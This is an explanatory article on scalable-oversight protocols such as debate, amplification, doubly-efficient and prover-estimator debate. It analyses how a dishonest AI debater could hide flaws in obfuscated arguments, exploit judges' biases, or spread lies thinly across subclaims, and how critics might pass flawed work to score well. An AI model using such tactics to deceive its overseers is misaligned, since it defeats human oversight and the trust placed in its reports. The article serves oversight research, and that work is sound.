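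With 16 leaves that anyone can check, the copies would examine all of them and find the false one. Barnes and Christiano expected difficulty when a tree is too large to work through and includes questions that the model cannot answer. For example, if an overseer splits the RSA-2048 question into tiny intervals, a model that gives the most likely answer for each one says "no factor here" every time, and the combined answer is wrong. If the overseer asks about a primality test instead, the answer is right. In less obvious cases, the overseer may not be able to tell which kind of tree they have.

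Amplification therefore also needs a default for questions the model cannot answer. If the model guesses the most likely answer, the overseer will accept some false conclusions. If the model answers "I don't know" and the overseer stops there, the overseer also discards every sound argument that contains such a question.

Barnes offered only a short argument for this version of the problem, with no experiment. Human trials of amplification are also harder to arrange than trials of debate. Barnes told Filan that a tree with 30 nodes would need 30 people, because no one is allowed to know the whole context, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

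### Requiring a report on every part

Developers could repair the ladder by requiring critics to report separately on every leaf. A critic who skipped leaf 9 would then have to admit it or make a specific claim that the judge could check.

Huang and colleagues tested a related method in which a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof if it finds an error at any stage. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, check 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad problems. With a single check of the whole proof, it rejected 8% of the correct solutions and, judging from the overall score they report, missed about 34% of the flawed ones. Checking the parts as well cut the misses to 18% but raised wrong rejections to 15%. They also found that dividing the proof worked better than using the same amount of computation to check the whole proof repeatedly.

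Some of those rejections were justified. The researchers reviewed 20 supposedly correct solutions that GPT-5-mini had rejected and found that it had identified critical errors in ten and minor errors in six. The other four objections were nonsense. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 out of 20 objections were nonsense.

Part-by-part reports work for the hidden flaw only if the critic can examine every leaf. A critic with time for one leaf could truthfully report "checked" once and "not checked" 15 times. This is more informative than a bare no-flaw report, but the judge still wouldn't know whether those 15 leaves are sound. On a tree with a trillion leaves, the critic would have to write a trillion reports. And if the critic fills in "true" for leaves it cannot assess, the judge again has to check a random sample.

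Judgements about isolated steps can also be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A proof can also fail because one section uses a result from another under the wrong assumptions, or because the final conclusion doesn't match the original question. Lin and colleagues therefore review the whole proof after reviewing each section.

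### Auditing a share of no-flaw reports

The judge could also pick a random 5% of no-flaw reports and have auditors check every leaf of those arguments. The share found to be flawed estimates the chance of a flaw after a no-flaw report, which is what the judge most wants to know. If 59 audits in a row find nothing, the judge can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such reports are wrong, by the same arithmetic as for leaves.

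Audits can also discourage critics from hiding flaws they know about. If a critic earns one point for each no-flaw report and auditors recheck one report in 20, a penalty of more than 20 points for a missed flaw means that a critic who passes an argument they know is flawed will lose points on average. This removes one reason for a high miss rate, but it does not help a critic who knows the conclusion is false and cannot find the false leaf. That critic will prefer to say that there is a flaw somewhere, and the judge must again decide how much weight to give that objection. Auditing a share of these objections too would show how often each critic's suspicions are right, and would discourage critics from using them to avoid risk.

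All of this depends on auditors who can find the flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks verifiers' reports against known errors. It treats an empty list of errors as a verdict that the proof is correct, and records any known errors that the verifier missed. Without a list of known errors, auditors have to search for flaws themselves, which they can do for 16 leaves but not for a trillion. If they check only part of a huge tree and find nothing, they add another report of no flaw, and the measured error rate will be lowest where authors have hidden their flaws best.

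The audited arguments also have to resemble the ones the judge relies on. An author who has learned which flaws critics miss can produce worse arguments than the audits have measured. And 95% of no-flaw reports are never audited, so the judge may act on several mistaken ones before anyone discovers a dangerous pattern.

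## 2024: writing out the whole argument, and testing whether its parts can be solved

Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a judge can trust debate only on arguments that somebody could write out in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released their work on doubly-efficient debate in 2023 and presented it at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. They showed how much checking a second debater can save the judge on such arguments. Their rules defeat obfuscated arguments because the opponent has time to check every step.

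### One debater writes every step, the other names one

The motivating example is a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But developers can't pay lawyers to read a whole contract each time they score a draft.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat such a task as a program with T steps. Some steps are mechanical, and others ask a question that needs human judgement, such as whether a clause is ambiguous. The debaters predict what a person would answer. Only the judge puts questions to real people, so only the judge's questions cost human time. The debate has three moves:

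1. Alice writes out the result of every step, including her predictions of what people would say.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

To find a flaw, Bob runs the program and compares his results with Alice's. Her first entry that differs from his is a wrong step, because all the earlier entries match. If Alice's final answer is false, some entry must differ, so she cannot hide the lie even with unlimited computing power. If her answer and all her steps are right, she wins wherever Bob points.

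If solving the problem without a debate takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is only slightly faster than T. For a million steps, the extra factor is about 20. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

Under these rules, the argument with 1,024 leaves would fail, because Bob would check every leaf and name the false one. Alice could not make the factoring argument at all, because she would have to write out about 2^1024 trial divisions, which no computer can do.

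Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a recursive version for programs that use little memory. Alice states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through the run. Bob says which half contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half until one step remains. As in the prime-counting debate, Bob always knows which half to choose because he can redo the computation himself.

The protocol also works when Alice has to come up with the solution. She might propose a plan, justify each part of it, and then carry it out. The judge again checks one disputed step, provided people could in principle check the entire justification.

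The judge still has to be right about that step. If people reliably accept a certain kind of false step, a dishonest debater needs only one such step to reach a false conclusion, and Bob gains nothing by pointing to it. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this bias as a problem for future work.

### When people disagree about a step

Asking one person won't settle a step that people disagree about, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice give probabilities. In their example, a researcher wants a review of the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear flaw. Alice leaves one out and predicts that 75% of people would agree it is flawed. If Bob disputes the figure, the judge polls people about that study, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

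If Bob doesn't dispute it, the debaters draw an answer at random with the stated probability and continue from there. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum decides the answer. Neither side can steer the result if the other picks fairly.

A dishonest Alice could shift every probability by an amount too small for a poll to detect, and over many steps these shifts could change the conclusion. To rule this out, the program has to be K-Lipschitz, which limits how strongly its output can react to small changes:

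|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

Here M is the program, x is its input, O is the way people really answer, and O′ is any other way they might answer. The left side is the change in the chance that the program outputs "yes". The right side is K times the largest change in the chance that people say "yes" to any one question z.

An average meets the condition easily. If each of 100 people becomes one percentage point more likely to say yes, the expected share of yes answers rises by one point, so K is about 1. But if the program computes whether the number of yes answers is odd, and each answer has a 1% chance of flipping, the result is wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it almost meaningless to ask for a statistic that a single person's error can reverse. The stability assumption in later debate protocols is related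 to this condition.

When this condition holds, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human judgements grows with K² instead of T. This reduces the number of judgements only if K is well below the square root of T. A conjunctive argument with 100 nearly certain steps has a K close to 100, far above the square root of 100, which is 10, so the random version does not reduce the number of judgements for the kind of argument that troubled Barnes and Christiano.

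The number of judgements can also be huge even if it stays constant. With K = 1 and the constants in the published proof, the judge collects about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. The judge rejects Alice's prediction if it misses the poll's result by about 0.17 percentage points or more, and an ordinary poll needs about 350,000 people for a 95% margin of error that small. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a tighter analysis might need fewer answers. But developers could hardly pay for even 350,000 answers in every debate, so for now the result only shows what is possible in principle.

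The judge may not need Bob if the program's output would stay the same even with a fraction e of the human answers wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. They replace the opponent with spot-checks. Alice first commits to her predicted answers, in one version by sending a checksum, a short string calculated from all of them. This makes it hard for her to change an answer after she learns which ones the judge will check. In their most efficient version, the judge then checks a number of answers proportional to 1/e. They cite a proof that no single-debater method can work for every computation, because some outputs depend on every answer being right.

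Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless raters, but it would not help with a long conjunctive argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the program asks about each one nine times. A dishonest debater can falsify one step by lying about five of its nine answers. Random checks would have to cover more than 4,000 of the 9,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding a lie, so the judge would do better to check each step once.

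### Proofs that a computer can check in full

In mathematics, a computer can do all the checking if somebody writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel tests every step against the rules of logic. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

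*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 of the proof's files compiled without errors. One independent checker then accepted the full proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. When a computer can check every line in minutes, there is no need to check only a sample, so an author gains nothing by making a flaw hard to find.

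The checker could be faulty, and Lean has had a bug that could let false proofs through. Programmers have therefore written versions of the checker in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound. Some older checkers could not process part of the Riemann proof, and Sutherland recorded that they had "declined" rather than accepted or rejected it. A judge who was told only "no flaw found" could not have known whether a checker had read the whole proof or stopped early.

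People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean would reject any proof of this statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof.

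For the Riemann hypothesis, this part was easy. Mathlib already contained a short definition that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof's conclusion matched it. This part is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof took decades. An AI-written Lean proof of it relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

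A formal proof may also prove something other than what the accompanying paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper came with checked code might assume so. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution.

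A checked proof can also be correct without anyone understanding why it works. Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This matters less to a judge who only needs to know whether the theorem is true than to one who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere.

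The most important limit for oversight is that few questions have a complete formal statement. No proof checker can decide whether a contract clause is fair or whether a caffeine study has a clear flaw. A person, or a model that predicts a person's answers, has to judge many of the steps in a full check of such questions.

### When the full argument is too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate also requires somebody to write the argument out in terms that people can check. Brown-Cohen's June 2024 essay, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why this may be impossible even for a problem that an AI can solve easily. A language model might learn a quick method from its vast training data, while a justification that people can follow might be as long as the data.

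The extended Church-Turing thesis is the conjecture that a standard computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever the AI does are both computations, so if the conjecture holds, people's version of the argument should be at most polynomially longer than the AI's. This is some reassurance, but a polynomial increase can still be large. If the length grows with the cube of the number of steps, an argument that takes the AI 10,000 steps would take people a trillion.

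To study this gap, the essay uses two oracles, which in complexity theory are black boxes that answer a question in one step. One represents human judgement, and the other represents what the debaters have learned. Either can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debaters' oracle gives the same answer as the human one whenever that answer is "yes" or "no", and it also answers some questions that the human one can't. A program can break down any answer from the debaters' oracle into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

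Suppose Alice's solution has 1,000 steps that only the debaters can judge, and each of these breaks down into 1,000 steps that people can judge, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes the first 1,000, Bob disputes one, Alice breaks down only that one, and Bob picks one of the resulting steps for the judge, so she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With four levels instead of two, she would write 4,000 instead of a trillion.

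This saving depends on Bob knowing which step to dispute. But the debaters' oracle may answer "I don't know" to all 1,000 of Alice's questions, and she can still write "no" every time. If exactly one answer should be "yes", neither debater knows which. Bob would have to break down all 1,000 steps to find it, which brings back the full million. The intervals in the factoring argument are an example.

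### Challenging the arguer with planted solutions

Bob may be able to show that Alice can't answer such questions even if he doesn't know which of her answers is false. The essay proposes that he create a similar question whose answer he already knows. For factoring, he picks two secret primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product.

For example, Bob multiplies 101 by 103 to get 10,403, and asks the copy whether this number has a factor between 52 and 101. If the copy says no, as Alice did for every interval in her own argument, Bob reveals that 101 × 103 = 10,403, which the judge can check. In a real challenge, the primes would have hundreds of digits. The critic plants solutions to test the arguer, much as McAleese and colleagues planted bugs to test critics.

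Under the modified rules, Bob can dispute one of Alice's steps as before or pose a planted question. If the copy fails to answer it correctly, he may continue the debate on that question, whose solution he knows. If the copy answers correctly, he has to choose a step from Alice's argument. An arguer who can solve such questions therefore passes the test, while one who can't has to defend an answer that Bob can refute.

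For the challenge to work, Bob must be able to create questions whose solutions he knows but that are hard for everyone else, and Alice must be unable to tell them apart from the questions in her own argument. If Bob's primes follow a recognisable pattern, the copy can answer "I don't know" to his questions while Alice keeps making confident claims about the real ones.

### Where planted solutions work and where they fail

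Bob can plant solutions in several well-known kinds of problem. In k-SAT, a family of logic puzzles that includes 3-SAT, he chooses the true and false values first, then writes clauses they satisfy. In a clique problem, the solver looks for a group of nodes in a network that are all linked to each other. Bob picks a group and adds the missing links. A group much larger than such networks normally contain would stand out, so he has to limit its size.

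The essay's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string that looks random. In proof-of-work, the puzzle behind Bitcoin mining, the solver receives a random string and has to find a second string such that the hash of the two meets a fixed target. Bob can't easily create such a puzzle with a known solution, because finding a pair that meets the target is hard.

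The obstacle disappears if each puzzle comes with its own target. Bob can then pick both strings at random, calculate their hash, and make the result the target. Nobody who sees only the first string and the target can feasibly tell that he started from the solution. The essay suggests that planting works when Bob can choose the output that a solution must produce. But it is unclear how he could do this for problems in general and still create questions that look like the real ones.

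One way to guarantee that Bob has this freedom is to require the debaters to handle every kind of question together with its opposite. Bob can then pick a random candidate solution and ask the original question if the candidate solves it, or the opposite question if it doesn't, so he always has a solution to the question he asks.

This can make the test unfair to an honest arguer. Suppose Alice claims to know whether a route of at most a given length connects two towns on a road map without visiting any town twice. Computers answer this quickly. The opposite question, whether there is a longer route with no repeated towns, is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Bob could draw a long route at random and challenge Alice to find one. She might fail even though everything she said about short routes was true, and the protocol would lose completeness.

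Readers of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discussed whether such challenges are needed in most debates. One reader pointed out that it may often be hard to spread the chance of error over many leaves, as an obfuscated argument must. The reply was that weaker forms are common, as in any request for the best option of some kind. Alice gives the best answer she has found but may know that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win with more computing time, so developers could check whether giving either side extra time changes the verdict. This check wouldn't work for factoring, because no realistic amount of extra time would let Bob find the factor.

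In another exchange, a reader raised a more basic problem with the repair by asking why the fresh copy couldn't just answer "I don't know", which might be true. Suppose Alice created the original number and knows its factors. She can answer every question about it correctly, but a copy that has never seen Bob's number has no special knowledge of that number's factors. If the copy failed Bob's challenge, that would not show that Alice's original answers were wrong.

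The team replied that repeated failures would count as evidence only if the two sets of questions were known to be about equally difficult. It did not know how to define that similarity usefully, so it could not make the protocol work. But it had found a different protocol with better properties. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues released prover-estimator debate, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims and no longer has to find the false one.

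## 2025: prover-estimator debate, which asks for probabilities instead of a located flaw

Code reviewers often face something like an obfuscated argument. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer can be almost certain it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either. In earlier forms of debate, the reviewer would lose or at best draw. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer only has to estimate how likely each part is to work, and the programmer has to show that one of the estimates is wrong.

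### The rules

Alice, the prover, answers a question and argues for her answer. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a version of the protocol that corrects an error in the 2025 theorem. It has these steps:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. Alice earns a small opening payment if it matches her answer.
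2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these new probabilities decides which subclaims count as true for scoring, and therefore whether the current claim does. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
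5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. In the last round, the judge's answer takes the place of the random draw. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence for the judge, so she can't adapt it to the dispute.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Her reward in round k is

(1/ρ)^k × a × (v − p).

Bob's earlier probability for the current claim is p, and v is 1 if the draw or the judge makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The value of a is 1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The round number k counts down from d to 0. The argument's stability is measured by ρ. If Bob's estimate for each subclaim is off by at most some amount, his estimate for the claim above is off by at most ρ times that amount. Since ρ is normally greater than 1, the stake (1/ρ)^k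 grows each round and reaches one point in the last. The opening award is (1/ρ)^(d+1) points.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a 60% chance, Alice called this too low, and the stake is half a point. She gains 0.2 if the draw makes the claim true (0.5 × 0.4) and loses 0.3 if the draw makes it false (0.5 × 0.6). If Bob's estimates for the subclaims also make the claim 60% likely, her average gain is zero. She profits on average only if those estimates make the claim more than 60% likely.

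### Ten subclaims, one of them false

Suppose Alice uses the factoring argument to claim that a composite number is prime, and divides the range into ten intervals. Exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, and neither player can tell which.

Bob runs a primality test and gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true, so Alice misses the opening reward. He then gives each of the ten subclaims a 10% chance of being false, but he also has to make clear that exactly one is false. If he treated them as independent, the chance that all ten are true would be 35% (0.9^10), which contradicts his 0% for the main claim. Alice could exploit this by calling the 0% too low.

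Suppose Alice now picks an interval small enough for the judge to check immediately, and the stake is one point. If she says Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the interval is empty, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it contains the factor. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying the 90% is too high reverses the gains and losses, so it also averages zero. If she divides the interval into ten smaller ones, Bob can give each a 1% chance of containing the factor, and she is no better off.

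Bob would also lose points if he had the same doubts about a sound argument. Suppose the number is prime, so all ten subclaims are true, but Bob gives the same estimates as before. Alice can pick any interval, call his 90% too low and gain 0.1 every time. If Bob had given 100% throughout, he would have lost points only at the opening, and far fewer of them.

To distinguish two arguments that look alike when the judge checks a single step, the protocol has Bob state how much he doubts each part instead of reporting that he found no flaw. Alice then has to do better than his estimates. The default verdict also changes, so that Alice scores zero on average if neither player can locate the flaw.

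Alice can also gain from partial knowledge. If she has good reason to think there is a 30% chance that the factor lies in the seventh interval, she can call Bob's 90% too high and gain 0.2 on average. Bob can prevent this by giving that subclaim 70%, provided he has the same information. Knowing that a subclaim is true helps Alice too. Trial division quickly rules out small factors, so if Bob leaves an interval of small numbers at 90%, she can call that too low and gain 0.1. Bob therefore has to account for everything Alice can work out, but he doesn't have to solve problems that neither of them can solve.

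### Why the stakes grow

A dishonest Bob might reject a correct answer and spread his error so thinly over the subclaims that no single estimate looks far wrong. Because the stakes grow, this strategy doesn't benefit him.

If ρ = 2 and d = 2, the opening payment is 0.125 and the stakes in the three rounds are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Alice correctly answers yes, but Bob gives her answer only a 20% chance of being right. This lowers her average opening payment from 0.125 to 0.025, so his lie has saved him 0.1 so far.

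Alice calls the 20% too low. If Bob gives truthful estimates for the subclaims, they imply that the main claim is certain, and she gains 0.2 (0.25 × 0.8). To avoid this, he has to give estimates that still imply 20%, which is 80 points below the truth. Because the argument is stable with ρ = 2, at least one of those estimates must be off by 40 points or more. Alice knows the right answers, so she picks that subclaim. If Bob lies again to stay consistent, one of his next estimates must be off by at least 20 points.

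| When Bob's lie catches up with him | Size of his error | Stake | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is truthful about the first subclaims | 80 points | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| He is truthful about the next subclaims | at least 40 points | 0.5 | at least 0.2 |
| The judge decides the last claim | at least 20 points | 1 | at least 0.2 |

His error can halve each round, but the stake doubles, so he loses at least 0.2 no matter when he stops lying, which is more than the 0.1 he saved. If every stake had stayed at 0.25, he could have lied until the last round and lost as little as 0.05, so lying would have left him better off.

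### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest ones. For completeness, suppose that Alice knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim that might come up, and that her argument is stable. Then she has a strategy that earns an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, however much computing power he has. The two conditions may each fail on a small fraction of questions, and the guarantee then covers the rest.

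For soundness, the theorem says that for every prover there is an estimator who holds the prover's average reward to at most

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that can be as small as the developers like if Bob is allowed more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 2, a truthful Alice earns at least 0.125. If she is right on only 80% of questions, a good enough Bob holds her to 0.1 plus η. If η is 0.0125, her limit is 0.1125, so she would do better to tell the truth.

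This second part doesn't require stability, and it applies even if Alice deliberately chooses subclaims that nobody can answer. The reward for an unstable argument may be too small for Alice to use it, even if its answer is right, so the protocol gives up some completeness to keep soundness.

Both parts assume the judge's answers are correct. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if people always found claims with a negative tone improbable and claims with a positive tone probable. Alice chooses and words the subclaims, so she can take advantage of this bias. Bob could predict the biased answers and copy them, but they may contradict each other, and Alice could then exploit the contradictions. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a serious problem and said it might make even the full argument tree unsafe, before anyone tries to shorten it with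 a debate.

### An estimator that can pass Alice's tests

The ten intervals were an easy case because Bob could see that each was equally likely to be the false one. In general, he needs estimates that Alice can't beat even when she has chosen the subclaims to make his job difficult and knows something about only some of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt an idea about predictions to prove that such estimates exist.

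Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. The board receives patients' files with either their real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's predictions. If the program gives a patient a 70% chance, for example, the invented outcome is survival 70% of the time. The predictions pass if no test available to the board can tell the two sets apart. Formally, for every test A in some class,

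|P(A accepts a real outcome) − P(A accepts an invented outcome)| ≤ ε.

The predictions don't have to be close to the truth. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible test can distinguish them. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance is off by 50 percentage points for each one, yet it passes. Dwork and colleagues note that this is also a weakness, because a wrong model can pass every efficient inspection.

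In a debate, the subclaims correspond to the patients and Alice to the board. Each interval either contains a factor or doesn't, so Bob's 90% is never exactly right, but he only needs estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. If she could regularly gain by calling his estimates too high or too low, her strategy would be a way to distinguish them from the truth.

The proof applies this twice in every round. First, Bob's estimates for the new subclaims give Alice almost the same average reward as the true answers would. Second, with the true answers, her reward depends on whether she can tell which way his previous estimate was wrong, and on average she barely can. Each round therefore gives her very little. The rest of her reward is the opening payment, which depends on how often her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. She can't distinguish that estimate from the truth either,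 so she agrees with it about as often as she is right.

### Building the estimator, and why nobody can do it this way

To show that a small Bob is enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how to build one for a fixed Alice. Bob starts by giving every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. The procedure then looks for a test, which may consult Alice's strategy, that separates his estimates from the true answers by at least δ on average. For instance, if most subclaims are true but Bob gives each a 50% chance, a test that counts true subclaims will separate the two easily. The procedure moves Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction the test indicates, then looks for another test. It stops when no test can separate them by that much.

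This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for making repeated small corrections, and known results limit how many it can need. The bound in the proof is about 9 times the number of combinations, divided by δ². Two subclaims have four combinations, so with δ = 0.1 the procedure stops after at most about 3,600 corrections. Once built, Bob doesn't need the true answers. He computes his estimates by going through the stored corrections in order and consulting Alice's strategy for each.

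The size of the finished Bob grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per round and n is the length of the question. For the example with ρ = 2, d = 2 and η = 0.0125, and with two subclaims per round, this is about 3.3 million times n, before an unspecified constant. With ten subclaims per round it is 84 million times larger still, because Bob has to keep track of 1,024 combinations. These are upper limits, and a simple pattern such as "exactly one is false, and it could be anywhere" needs far less. But in general the protocol works only if Alice divides each claim into a few parts.

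A bigger obstacle is that nobody can carry out the construction. Each correction compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which for the interval claims would mean knowing the factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that finding the true answers takes exponential computation. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large, but it doesn't give a practical way to find him.

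Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, lists this as an open problem in its research agenda. The institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* suggests that an exponential-time procedure is probably unavoidable in general, and invites researchers to prove this or find a counterexample. It also asks for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time procedure would work.

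In practice, developers would have to train Bob with the rewards from the debates. These rewards carry some information even when nobody knows the right answer to the original question, because Bob loses points whenever Alice finds a predictable error in his estimates. The theorem proves that a small Bob exists, but not that this training will find him. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to set out the full argument a developer would need to show that a system trained by debate is safe. Their only evidence on this point is that efficient methods exist for solving much simpler leader-follower games, where every strategy can be listed in a table. They call this weak evidence and leave open whether gradient training would succeed in a realistic time. One reason for doubt is that a model may know something through heuristics learned from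 many examples, and turning these into step-by-step arguments could take enormous trees. In an early experiment reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that the incentives did not reliably produce the intended behaviour under gradient training.

### Why Alice has to move first

Bob's construction assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed. If she changes it, the tests he has to withstand also change, and he may need different estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore analyse the game as one with a leader and a follower. Alice commits to a strategy, knowing that Bob will then respond as well as he can. When neither can do better under these conditions, the game is in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

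They prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions, where ε measures how closely the conditions hold. With ε = 0.01, she is right more than 95% of the time. The 5ε comes from comparing what she earns with what she could have earned by being honest. Count rewards in units of 1/ρ^(d+1), the honest payment. Honest play would earn Alice at least 1 − 2ε, since the argument may be unstable, or she may not know the answers, on a few questions. If she is wrong on a fraction γ of questions, a good Bob can hold her to 1 − γ + ε. Each player may also fall short of their best play by up to ε. For Alice to be content with her strategy,

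1 − γ + 3ε ≥ 1 − 2ε,

so γ can be at most 5ε.

The conditions are stricter than they may seem because even rare failures can cancel the reward for honesty, which is much smaller than the full point at stake in the last round. In the example with a reward of 0.125, ε = 0.01 allows stability to fail on only one question in 800, and the same limit applies to Alice's knowledge of the answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. They also suggest that developers can use Alice's average reward to check whether training has worked. She should be answering correctly if her average stays near the reward for honest play, but training has failed if it falls below a known threshold.

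But a high reward for Alice is reassuring only if Bob is playing well. Suppose he gives every interval a 50% chance of being empty. Alice can call this too low and gain 0.4 on average (0.9 − 0.5), even though she lied about the number. The theorem limits her reward against the best Bob of a certain size, so developers would need separate evidence that their Bob was close to the best. They could test this by holding Alice fixed, training Bob further, and checking whether her reward drops. If it doesn't, either Bob was already playing well or the training can't find the improvement. A critic's miss rate poses a similar problem, but here developers measure whether Bob's estimates can be beaten instead of how many flaws he finds.

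### A guarantee about averages

The soundness guarantee covers Alice's average reward over many questions, but it gives little assurance that she is right in a particular debate. In the example with ten intervals, a dishonest Alice who calls 90% too low gains 0.1 in nine debates out of ten. Each time, the judge sees an empty interval, just as in a debate about a real prime. She loses only when she happens to pick the interval with the factor, so her incentive to tell the truth comes from the average.

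The guarantee also doesn't limit which questions Alice gets wrong. If she is wrong on 1% of them, she loses about 1% of the honest payoff, whether they are trivial or the most important ones in the set. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their main argument to settings where a small number of mistakes can't cause a disaster. Their example is an AI research agent working in a sealed datacentre. The developers keep training the agent during use, so that its incentives stay the same, and regularly reset the datacentre.

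A single error could matter more in the agent's final output, which is a research paper. Buhl and colleagues would run several debates about the paper and use it only if it passes all of them. This makes a dishonest Alice less likely to succeed by luck. If she has a 90% chance of winning each debate, her chance of winning ten independent debates is about 35%. Repeating the debate helps much less if Bob's estimates have the same weakness every time.

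### Bob has to know what Alice knows

In the soundness proof, Bob can consult Alice's strategy at every step of his calculation without having to trust her answers. He can work out which subclaim she would pick and whether she would call his estimate too high or too low, then adjust the estimate before she can gain from challenging it. If she would always call his estimate for the seventh interval too high, for example, he can lower it.

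This fails if Alice has private information. Suppose she created the composite number and knows where the factor is, while Bob knows only that the number is composite. She claims that the number is prime, and he gives each interval a 90% chance of being empty. She can then pick an empty interval, call his estimate too low, and gain 0.1. Or she can pick the interval with the factor, call his estimate too high, and gain 0.9. The second move exposes the flaw in her own argument, but she still gains from it because her gains depend on Bob's errors, not on defending her first answer.

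A reader asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that he and his colleagues had long assumed that both players know the same things. In practice, the players would be copies of the same model or very similar models. Bob would also need to see Alice's context or her reasoning, since copies with different information can know different things. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, Irving expected her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. He wrote that any protocol of this type needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" condition. Chen and colleagues objected to debate partly because it needs such evenly matched models.

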